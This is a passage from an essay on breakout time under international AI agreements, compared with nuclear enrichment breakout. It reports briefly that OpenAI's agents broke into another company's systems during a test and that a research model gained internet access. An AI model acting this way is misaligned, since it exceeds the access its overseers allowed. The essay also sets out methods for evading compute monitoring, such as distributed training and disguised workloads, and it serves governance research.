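Some proposals do both. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two, by Miotti and by Aguirre, that would prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP and also cap a cluster's speed. Dividing one limit by the other gives the shortest time in which a cluster that obeys the speed cap could break the run limit:

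| Proposal | Run limit | Cluster limit | Shortest time to the run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP a second | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP a second | 116 days |
| Scher and colleagues, unmonitored clusters only | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 2 years |

These times assume that the chips run at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, each run would take two and a half times as long.

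Limiting clusters is more disruptive than limiting runs because it also restricts harmless work. Aguirre's cap equals about 100,000 H100s and Miotti's about 10,000, so some existing data centres would have to shrink or divide their chips into separate groups, even if they only served customers. A limit on runs would let them continue. Cluster limits also depend on separate clusters being unable to work together, which may become less true as methods for training across several sites improve.

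Scher and colleagues compromise by applying their cluster limit only outside monitored facilities. Inside these facilities, a country can keep any number of chips if it uses them for permitted work. The long breakout time therefore applies to small unmonitored clusters. Protection against prohibited training on large declared clusters comes from inspectors and the threat of a response.

Another approach is to choose a breakout time first and then set limits that would achieve it. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes keeping every actor two to three years from a dangerous capability. An agreement that permitted more capable models would allow each actor to hold fewer chips. This approach targets the breakout time directly, but nobody can yet calculate that time reliably, which is a problem for any end point based on capability.

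### The thresholds in the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains four main thresholds:

| Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training above this |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training run above this |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities |

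They would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers can only test that after training a model, when it may be too late. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI compares not knowing how much training is dangerous to driving through fog towards a cliff, and argues for braking early.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the training compute of some strong models from 2025, and a run of that size would cost around a million dollars. MIRI expected an agreement to take another one or two years to come into force, and better algorithms would make runs of the same size more capable in that time. The limit was set low to allow for this.

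The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published many of them for anyone to download. An agreement can't stop people from using the published models, but it might stop them from making large improvements. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, and sets the limit at a tenth of the limit for new models.

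Hobbyists are unlikely to violate the 10^22 FLOP threshold by accident, because a run of that size would occupy 16 H100s for about a week on the draft's assumptions. Scher and colleagues also say that models trained with this much compute have so far appeared harmless. Above this level, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a run in writing, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.

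The cluster limit follows from the other thresholds. An actor with 16 H100s could easily reach 10^22 FLOP but would find 10^24 impractical. Few individuals own that many H100s. The draft also counts a cluster as too large if its chips have more memory than the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s have combined. The master copy of a model like Beam would not fit in 1,280 gigabytes.

A lower cluster limit would be very hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. MIRI's post says that even the proposed limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

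#### Are the limits too strict?

A reader of MIRI's post objected that governments might find the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP politically unacceptable because it is far below the thresholds in existing law. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. The reader suspected that political feasibility had determined the legal thresholds. MIRI replied that it had mainly considered safety.

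The comparison with existing laws is weaker than it looks, because those laws impose duties on developers above the threshold but do not ban the training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that all existing compute thresholds apply only to training, not inference. It argues that a capability that normally needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model did much more computation each time it was used. If that is right, a limit that looks a hundred times too strict could be about right.

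A better objection is that the draft would stop ordinary commercial developers as well as the companies at the frontier. Beam's main run was more than three times the limit, and Reflection AI completed it in about three weeks as the first stage of its first openly released model. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but not for general-purpose models like this one.

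A low limit also gives other parties an earlier warning, and the value of this depends on how much training a dangerous model needs. Suppose an actor starts a prohibited run on 100,000 H100s, and inspectors notice as soon as it passes the limit:

| Training needed for a dangerous model | Time left after passing 10^24 FLOP | Time left after passing 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | None |
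| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | 116 days |

The stricter limit adds only a month to almost four months of warning if danger begins at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it provides all of the warning if danger begins at 10^26 FLOP. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the case for the stricter limit depends on how much a government would give up for the extra month.

### Building new capacity instead

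Scher and colleagues consider the opposite objection, that their plan is too lenient because it lets countries keep their chips. Dismantling data centres would lengthen breakout time, and we can estimate roughly how much from construction records.

Finke considers a country that already has the chips but is only starting on the buildings. Citing the research group Epoch AI, Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest planned time for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Smaller facilities might take less time, and builders may get faster.

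Having to build the data centre first would increase the time needed for a 10^24 FLOP run on 100,000 chips from days to at least four months, and for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run from about five months to nine. Removing the buildings but leaving the chips therefore helps most against smaller runs.

Breakout would take much longer if countries also dismantled their existing chips and the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose not to propose this because people would lose access to today's AI models, and because they are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

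Their optimism needs more support for the largest sites. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, but an actor with 100,000 H100s and everything prepared could pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Inspectors would have to be on site already, or monitoring equipment would have to raise the alarm without them. Other governments would then have to act before the run reached a dangerous size. Sanctions usually take much longer to have an effect, so the plan depends on someone being able to switch off or disable the data centre.

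## How does hidden capacity change the estimate?

Hidden capacity usually makes breakout slower, but it can leave other parties less time to respond. A hidden plant or data centre has to be small enough to escape notice, so it produces less each day than a declared one. Other parties may not know it exists, so they may start responding late or not at all.

Suppose a state could reach the prohibited result in 100 days at a declared site, where inspectors would notice by day 10. Other parties would have 90 days to respond. At a hidden site, the same work would take 300 days, but nobody would find out until day 280, leaving only 20 days to respond. If nobody found out before the state finished, other parties would have no time to respond, however slow the work was.

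An estimate for a covert route therefore also depends on how much capacity the actor could hide and how likely others are to find it in time. Analysts know far less about either than about declared plants.

### A small plant with a large head start

A stock of highly enriched uranium makes a small hidden plant much more useful. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran Watch estimated what Iran could do with hidden plants of several sizes. The smallest has 1,044 centrifuges and would cover about two and a half basketball courts. The table shows how long that plant would take to make enough weapons-grade uranium for five weapons from each starting material. The last column shows how many centrifuges would be needed to do it in 45 days, assuming output grows in proportion to the number of centrifuges.

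| Feed | Enrichment work | Time with 1,044 centrifuges | Centrifuges needed to finish in 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% uranium | 560 SWU | 45 days | 1,044 |
| 5% uranium | 5,990 SWU | 16 months | About 11,000 |
| Natural uranium | 19,460 SWU | 4.2 years | About 36,000 |

Iran was running about 18,000 centrifuges at its declared plants in May 2025. To complete a breakout in 45 days, it would have to hide twice that number if it started from natural uranium, or about 6% of that number if it started from its uranium enriched to 60%.

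These times assume that each weapon takes 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, and that Iran has access to at least 167 kg of its 60% enriched uranium, about two-fifths of what it held in May 2025. They also assume a mix of three advanced Iranian centrifuge types running continuously, with each centrifuge doing 4 to 6.6 SWU a year. They don't include the time needed to build the plant, install the centrifuges or make the weapons.

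Iran Watch calls its times theoretical minimums, but it assumes that the plant leaves only 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails. With 20% in the tails, the separative work formula gives about 260 SWU, so the same plant would finish in three weeks but use about 206 kg of the stock instead of 167 kg.

It is uncertain whether Iran has 1,044 centrifuges to spare. The IAEA has not monitored Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021. As an illustration, Iran Watch calculates that if Iran has since made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites, it would have over 1,300 in reserve. Nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges were also installed but idle at the time of the strikes, and some may have survived.

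The estimate's largest omission is the time needed to build and equip the plant. A state starting from nothing might spend most of its breakout time on construction, while one that already has a hidden plant needs only weeks. Nobody outside Iran can say which case applies to Iran, because inspectors have never visited its fourth enrichment plant.

Hiding a plant gets harder the longer it runs. Iran Watch assumes that the risk of detection depends on how conspicuous the activity is and how long it lasts, because every day brings another chance that an insider talks or someone makes a mistake. In the simplest version, if the chance of discovery on any day is p, then the chance of staying hidden for n days is:

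(1 − p)^n

If the plant had a 0.2% chance of being discovered each day, a figure chosen purely for illustration, it would have a 91% chance of staying hidden for the 45 days it needs with uranium enriched to 60%. That chance falls to 39% over the 16 months it needs with 5% uranium, and to 5% over the 4.2 years it needs with natural uranium. The 60% stock therefore helps a covert programme both by allowing a smaller plant and by reducing the time in which that plant could be discovered.

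Nobody knows the real daily chance of detection. Iran Watch thinks Israeli intelligence had penetrated Iran's programme so thoroughly that hiding centrifuges or uranium would be risky. Iran secretly built its Fordow plant, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, but the plant was exposed in 2009. We can't use cases like Fordow to estimate how often hiding works, because we only hear about the plants that someone found.

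### Chips that nobody can trace

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would move existing AI chips to monitored data centres and jointly control the supply of new ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by a contributor to the plan, reports the project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the countries could trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records.

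Astral Codex Ten then supposes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses all of it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculates that it would take "somewhere north of a decade" before that AI could improve itself fast enough to give China a decisive advantage.

In its analysis of covert programmes, the project estimates with 80% confidence that a skilful Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% figure is slightly above the top of this range. But the estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The project says that its members had different intuitions about covert programmes while writing the plan, and that they remain substantially uncertain.

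Nobody can trace 98.5% of chips today. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, mostly using public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It located the buildings for only 15%. Governments with access to sales records and the power to inspect should do much better, but they would have to locate many chips for which only the owner is known. Even if they reached 98.5%, about 300,000 chips would remain untraced.

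One branch of the Plan A scenario follows a hidden Chinese programme with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. If those chips worked together as efficiently as the clusters in the previous section, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half and finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The decade applies only to the project's own end point of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. An agreement that banned large training runs could not count on a decade of warning if the same chips were hidden.

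A programme of that size would be hard to power in secret with today's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 500,000 would need about 650 megawatts. But computing per watt is growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, chips five years newer could match 500,000 H100s on about 60 megawatts.

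### Would public research shorten the decade?

A reader of Plan A was baffled that a hidden programme would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. The slowdown takes full effect when superintelligence is only about a year away, and the plan requires AI developers to make their research public, so the programme could read all of it.

The reply was that progress depends heavily on computing capacity, and the hidden programme has very little. Before the slowdown, about 100 million H100-equivalents, half the world's total, would be used for AI research, compared with 500,000 in the hidden programme. The plan is also designed to get most of its progress from using more chips and to hold back improvements in algorithms, because a hidden programme can copy published methods but not chips.

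A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that second point. With a 200th of the computing capacity, the hidden programme would need 200 years to do one year's work if capacity were all that mattered. An estimate of about a decade therefore already assumes large gains from something other than capacity. If algorithms kept improving at today's threefold a year and the programme could copy every improvement, it would make up the 200-fold shortage in less than five years. If governments slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 13. A decade is therefore plausible if the plan slows algorithmic progress well below today's rate, but otherwise it is much too long.

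Another reader, responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, thought researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Tracing chips would then be of little use. This reader wanted governments to restrict publication of advanced AI research.

Defenders of the plan answered that it is already meant to slow such discoveries, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. One participant added that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would make a breakthrough by a small laboratory unlikely. Both that figure and the reader's "probably" are guesses.

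Restricting publication would also do more to stop private groups than to stop the parties to the agreement. The reader had suggested placing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. If they found an extremely efficient method, both governments would know it and each could use it in secret. These two governments are also the best able to hide a large programme.

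A hidden programme that did need ten years would also have to go undetected for that long. If the daily chance of discovery were only 0.02%, a tenth of the figure used for the uranium plant, it would have a slightly less than even chance of lasting ten years. The scenario predicts that by 2040 detection will be good enough for both countries to be very confident that no such programme exists. This relies partly on improved lie detectors, though according to the scenario a programme of this size would very likely be found without them.

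### Training across many small sites

Developers normally keep their training chips in one place because the chips must exchange so much data. Newer methods greatly reduce this exchange by having separate sites train their own copies of a model for a while and then combine the results. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between a developer that spreads a training run over several clusters and a community whose members each contribute computers. A state with a covert programme would be doing the first.

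Splitting a training run across several sites weakens any limit on cluster size, because each site can stay below the limit while their combined size exceeds it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an unmonitored cluster would need at least two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but that minimum no longer holds if several such clusters can work together.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates a well-funded developer that uses only sites within this limit, connects them over home-quality internet and trains for up to two years. The last column shows how large a normal, efficient run in one data centre would have to be to produce an equally good model.

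| Size of run | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | At least 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 4,700 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Larger distributed runs waste much of their computation, about four-fifths of it at 10^26 FLOP. As the number of sites grows, their copies of the model diverge and combining them works less well. Each site also has little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Distributed training is therefore much better suited to breaking a low compute limit than to matching the best models.

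The simulation predicts the larger results by extrapolating from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, usually with pessimistic assumptions. Its latest check against a real distributed run used a model with 72 billion parameters.

Small sites are also hard to find from outside. Sixteen H100s would draw about 20 kilowatts, based on the power figure for 100,000. Inspectors already have trouble counting much larger sites. *How to Catch a GPU* gives estimates ranging from 335 to 1,325 for the number of data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts.

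The draft treaty always prohibited small clusters from training a model together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this rule would have been hard to enforce, because an owner whose site was discovered could deny doing anything wrong. MIRI's governance team therefore added the limit on a cluster's memory. The team estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

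MIRI also relies on three ways of finding the sites. Governments would locate and track nearly all chips when the agreement began, which would leave few to hide. Researchers who reported secret work would receive rewards and legal protection. The United States and China could inspect sites, at random or on suspicion, and look for evidence linking them to others. MIRI thinks a secret network would very probably fail, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians would have to visit each one.

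That argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run but much weaker for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which the draft also bans. Two sites and 32 chips would be enough for the smaller run, so a handful of people could keep it secret, and no plausible chip count would be accurate enough to show that 32 chips were missing. Detecting runs near the limit would depend mostly on informers and luck.

Other researchers agree that inspections will find less as sites get smaller. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip to remain effective even if developers split their work over small clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade. If both are right, governments will have to rely less on finding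 buildings and more on chip records and whistleblowers. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to make runs harder to shut down as well as harder to detect.

### Hidden work in a declared data centre

An actor can also leave its chips where inspectors can see them but hide what the chips are doing. Several studies from 2026 tested whether inspectors could tell training from permitted work without seeing the code or the data.

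In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a program to recognise AI training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 real runs on nine types of chip. The program was right 98.2% of the time.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the program to detect them. In the last round, the evader could study how the program worked. The retrained program recognised 43% to 87% of the training runs with disguises it had not seen before. When runs used several chips, it caught at least 99.6% of them under every disguise tried.

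The largest machine they tested had only eight chips, so the results may not hold for a whole data centre. The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute samples of permitted work. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment in a data centre of 100,000, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone. A more basic problem is that the owner controls the chips and could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume special hardware that prevents this, but such hardware does not yet exist.

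With a power meter outside the chips, inspectors don't need to trust the chips themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a fast probe on the power cables of a real chip to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. But inspectors would rarely get such close access, so Kimpson and colleagues asked what a meter on the whole building could detect.

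Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall in a steady rhythm that inference lacks. In simulated data, a method that tracks this rhythm as its speed changes detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

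Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise, and only one worked well. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but the detection method still caught 87% of these runs within a day. Most of the other runs would have escaped detection however long the meter ran. In a small experiment on a real chip, training with this disguise took 93% more computation to produce an equally good model.

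The time to an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. On 100,000 H100s, the strongest disguise would lengthen a run of 10^24 FLOP from about seven hours to over 13. The simulated meter raised an alarm on 44% of these runs within an hour and on 75% within six hours. Other parties would usually learn of the run before it passed the limit, though sometimes with only a few hours left.

These detection rates all come from a computer model of a data centre's power draw, and the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre to check it against. They designed the inference part of the model themselves. The method detects a rhythm in the power draw, and some permitted work has a similar rhythm, so an alarm would justify an inspection but would not prove a violation.

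Knowing that training is under way is enough if an agreement bans all training at a site. If it permits small runs, inspectors also need to know how much computation took place, and power readings are much worse at showing that. The energy used per operation varies with how the chip does the work, so the same electricity bill can cover very different amounts of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on what could be hidden, provided the chips have time to do it:

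most hidden work = (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in other energy use) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work could legitimately use anywhere from 1 to 1.5 units of energy per operation. Inspectors then have to accept any reading up to 1.5 units per declared operation. If declared and hidden operations each use 1 unit, the owner could do half as much hidden work as declared work without raising suspicion.

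Measurements on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, showed that in the worst case a power meter alone could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. The worst case fell to about 6% when inspectors had much more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same conditions. An agreement that permits some training would therefore need the owner's cooperation as well as a meter.

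## How do preparation and standby capacity shorten breakout?

An actor can do much of the work of a breakout before it breaks any limit. For both uranium and computing, the basic calculation is:

breakout time = (total work − work already done) / (capacity in use + idle capacity brought back) + remaining preparation

Breakout requires a certain amount of work, measured as separative work for uranium and as FLOP for AI. If a country or developer already has enriched uranium or a trained model, part of that work is done. Stored centrifuges or reserved chips add capacity, so the rest takes less time. Knowledge and experienced staff shorten the remaining preparation, and in AI a better algorithm also reduces the total work.

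| Preparation | Nuclear example | AI example | What it shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done in advance | Enriched uranium, separated plutonium | A trained model | Enrichment, irradiation or training |
| Idle equipment | Centrifuges in storage | Reserved chips | The same stages, by adding capacity |
| Knowledge | Weapons research | Unused algorithms | Building the device, or the amount of training needed |
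| People | Nuclear scientists and plant operators | Engineers who run permitted training | Set-up and repairs |

### Which preparations are legal?

Most of these preparations are legal, so breakout time can fall a long way without a violation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and separate plutonium for civilian purposes if they accept IAEA inspections. It doesn't limit how much material they hold or how many centrifuges they keep, so limiting Iran's required a separate agreement in 2015. The treaty bans manufacturing a weapon but doesn't define when research becomes manufacture. The 2015 agreement partly filled that gap by listing kinds of weapons-related work that Iran could not do.

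Civilian programmes also train people. In the 1990s, the Natural Resources Defense Council expected research on fast reactors and fusion, along with better computers and simulation software, to give many countries scientists with skills relevant to weapons. It worried more about material, which it called the "pacing factor" in acquiring a first weapon. If a country got just 10 gigawatts of its electricity from breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they use, its reactors and fuel plants would hold 100 to 200 tonnes of plutonium. This stock, equal to at least 12,500 significant quantities, could all be lawful.

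For Iran, material no longer set the pace by 2025. Which preparation matters most depends on which stage would otherwise finish last.

No agreement in force restricts any of the AI preparations in the table. Plan A would let companies research new algorithms as long as they published them, but an international body, the Consortium, would ban the use of any it judged too dangerous. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that a violator could adopt all the banned algorithms almost at once.

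### Latency and hedging

A country has nuclear latency if it could build weapons quickly but hasn't done so. Hedging means keeping that ability on purpose. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite defined hedging as a strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, the option of acquiring weapons within a few weeks to a few years. He thought Japan was the clearest example. But Japan's plutonium stock alone can't show whether its government is hedging, since a civilian fuel programme that fell behind schedule would leave the same amount.

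In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Vipin Narang (2017) divides nuclear hedgers by how far they have gone towards a weapon. Some only acquire the technology. Others keep the option open in case an ally abandons them, and a few develop much of a weapons programme but put off the decision to finish it. Two countries with equal stocks of nuclear material could therefore have very different amounts of work left.

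Researchers have measured latency in several ways. *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, 2007) scored countries on resources such as uranium deposits, trained engineers and electricity supply. *Almost Nuclear* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, 2015) listed the enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries built between 1939 and 2012. A list of plants is closer to what a breakout needs, but one that records only whether a country has a plant treats a laboratory and an industrial plant alike. Neither method estimates how long a breakout would take, which requires data on stocks and machines that outsiders have for few countries.

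The evidence on whether latency deters or provokes attack is mixed. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence without Arms*, uses statistics and case studies to argue that latency strengthens deterrence and increases a country's influence, but can also trigger conflict and arms races. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, explains why more latency isn't always more useful in bargaining. A country with very little latency can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while a country close to having one can't credibly promise to stop.

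Statistical studies have trouble separating cause from effect, because countries that expect to be attacked have more reason to seek latency. Iran's latency did not deter Israel and the United States from attacking in June 2025, when its breakout time was about a week. It is harder to say whether latency provoked the attack, because we don't know if they would have attacked a less capable Iran.

### Virtual arsenals

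Some writers on disarmament proposed using latency to replace nuclear weapons. Jonathan Schell (1984), in *The Abolition*, suggested that countries could abolish their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks. Michael Mazarr (1995), in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, proposed banning assembled, ready-to-use weapons while letting countries keep the parts and expertise. A surprise nuclear attack would become much harder, but an aggressor would still know that its victim could rearm.

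Most agreements try to make breakout slow, but a virtual arsenal depends more on making it equally slow for every country. If one country can rebuild its weapons in 30 days and its rival needs 40, the faster one has a nuclear monopoly for ten days and could use it to attack the slower one's factories. Nuclear material also matters more when no country has finished weapons. The Natural Resources Defense Council thought its case for cutting the significant quantity was especially strong in a world that relied on inspections instead of arsenals.

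Thomas Schelling, in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), thought such a world would be very unstable. He expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rebuilding nuclear weapons at short notice, so any serious crisis would start a race to rearm. Whichever country finished first could coerce or attack the others, and each would want to start early in case its rivals had already started.

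The same reasoning applies to an AI pause that leaves chips in place. Forethought argues that a country is tempted to resume AI development first if it fears that another will secretly do so. Virtual arsenals need either rebuilding times that stay equal or factories that can survive an attack, and AI agreements would need similar protection.

### Stored models

A trained model is the closest AI counterpart to a stock of enriched uranium. Its weights, or parameters, store the results of training that the owner doesn't have to repeat. Suppose a dangerous model needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training and an actor already has a model trained with 4 × 10^26. On 100,000 H100s, finishing the training would take 29 days, compared with 145 days from scratch. This assumes that training can continue efficiently from the old model, which may not be true if the dangerous model needs a different design.

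Stored weights from a small training run save much more time for an actor with few chips than for one with many. Repeating the main training run of Reflection AI's Beam model, for example, would take about three months on 1,000 H100s but less than a day on 100,000.

Weights can also outlast the chips that produced them. Forethought describes a violator that keeps copying its latest weights and methods to another location while it trains in secret. If other countries then destroyed its data centres, it would still have a head start in the race to rebuild.

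### OpenAI's paused training run

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training, while keeping its ability to resume, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer but continued smaller runs and evaluations.

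OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. OpenAI still had its staff, models and chips. Neither post says how many chips the run needed, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that training Astra took more than 100,000 chips. That many H100s could pass the draft treaty's training limit within hours.

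OpenAI used the hold to isolate its systems from the internet, expand its monitoring and test its safeguards, so the length of the hold doesn't measure how quickly the company could have restarted. An actor breaking an agreement could skip most of that work.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, which relays a report by Channel NewsAsia. OpenAI planned to resume quickly after these voluntary safety pauses, but an international pause that left the same chips and teams in place would leave the same capacity to resume.

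### The dry tinder argument

Plan A would leave existing chips in place and add many more. It would pause software progress in about 2030, when an intelligence explosion is close. In such an explosion, AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Computing capacity would keep growing during the pause, creating a compute overhang, meaning capacity that exists but that nobody may use to advance AI. Forethought compares this to people who keep a fire, the intelligence explosion, outside their city while filling the city with dry tinder.

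Forethought expects total computing capacity to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It takes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan, an estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

- In 2033, it would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, so a year's progress would take about two weeks.
- In 2040, it would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, so a year's progress would take about 14 hours.

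The growth figures are roughly right. Under the plan, capacity grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or 125-fold over three years. Forethought assumes one more year at that rate and then six at about 1.6-fold, which multiplies capacity by another 79, for a total of almost exactly 10,000-fold. But the plan gives a range of 1.3-fold to twofold for the later years, so a year's progress in 2040 would take between 5 and 37 hours.

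The conclusion depends much more on the fivefold speed-up, and on the assumption that it holds for four tenfold increases in a row. Nobody has observed AI research running on anything like 10,000 times today's capacity. The table shows how long a year's progress would take with smaller speed-ups:

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase | In 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 months | 3 weeks |
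| Threefold | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| Fivefold | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

A reader's comment on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives a good reason to doubt the shortest times. Some steps have to happen one after another, however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, researchers can't learn from it sooner. If such steps took up 5% of a year's work, more chips could not shorten that work to less than 18 days. The work could fit into a single day in 2040 only if such steps took up no more than about ten hours of the original year.

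Forethought's own earlier research, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, makes the 14 hours look even less likely. It simulates an explosion with no growth in computing capacity, in which progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times faster than in the recent past, and possibly more than ten times. Running a year of tenfold progress 625 times faster would fit ten years of ordinary progress into 14 hours. Forethought warns against trusting the simulation's exact numbers, and that caution applies even more to an extrapolation this long.

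The estimate also assumes that the violator controls the same share of the world's capacity as the leading project would have had in 2030. By the same rule, a secret project with a tenth of that share would take five times as long, about three days instead of 14 hours.

The argument holds despite most of these doubts, because it doesn't require an intelligence explosion that takes only a day. Even if each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, a year's progress would take about three weeks by 2040. Heinonen thought even three or four months would be an extremely short time to respond to Iran.

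How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. Forethought says that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly raise that risk. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10%, building the chips could raise it substantially.

### Why Plan A adds chips anyway

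The AI Futures Project wants AI to improve during the slowdown, partly so that better systems can help with safety research. Most of that improvement would come from chips, which a hidden programme can't copy.

More chips also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check. A model that reasoned in its own internal code, sometimes called "neuralese", might achieve the same results with less computation but would be harder to monitor. Forethought agrees that this is a major advantage of adding chips.

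A large lawful stock also makes hidden programmes less important. In the Plan A scenario, a hidden programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents has about 1/400 of the world's capacity. If world capacity grew 10,000-fold while the hidden programme stayed the same size, the programme's share would fall to about one four-millionth.

But the same growth makes an open breakout more dangerous. The plan therefore reduces the risk from a hidden programme but increases the risk from a collapse of the deal, which the project considers more likely. In a discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a 2026 round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a member of the project put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50%. The member gave a 10% chance that a hidden programme would by then have built an AI that outperforms top human experts without being detected.

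Plan A tries to limit that downside with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

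Forethought doubts that a country would carry out the threat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in retaliation. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new factories, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

China would have another reason to hold back. By 2040 it would have 20% of the world's computing capacity and the United States 35%. After the destruction, only reserve stocks would remain. China would hold 8% of these and the United States 80%, the same shares of capacity they had before the deal. China's capacity would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth of it.

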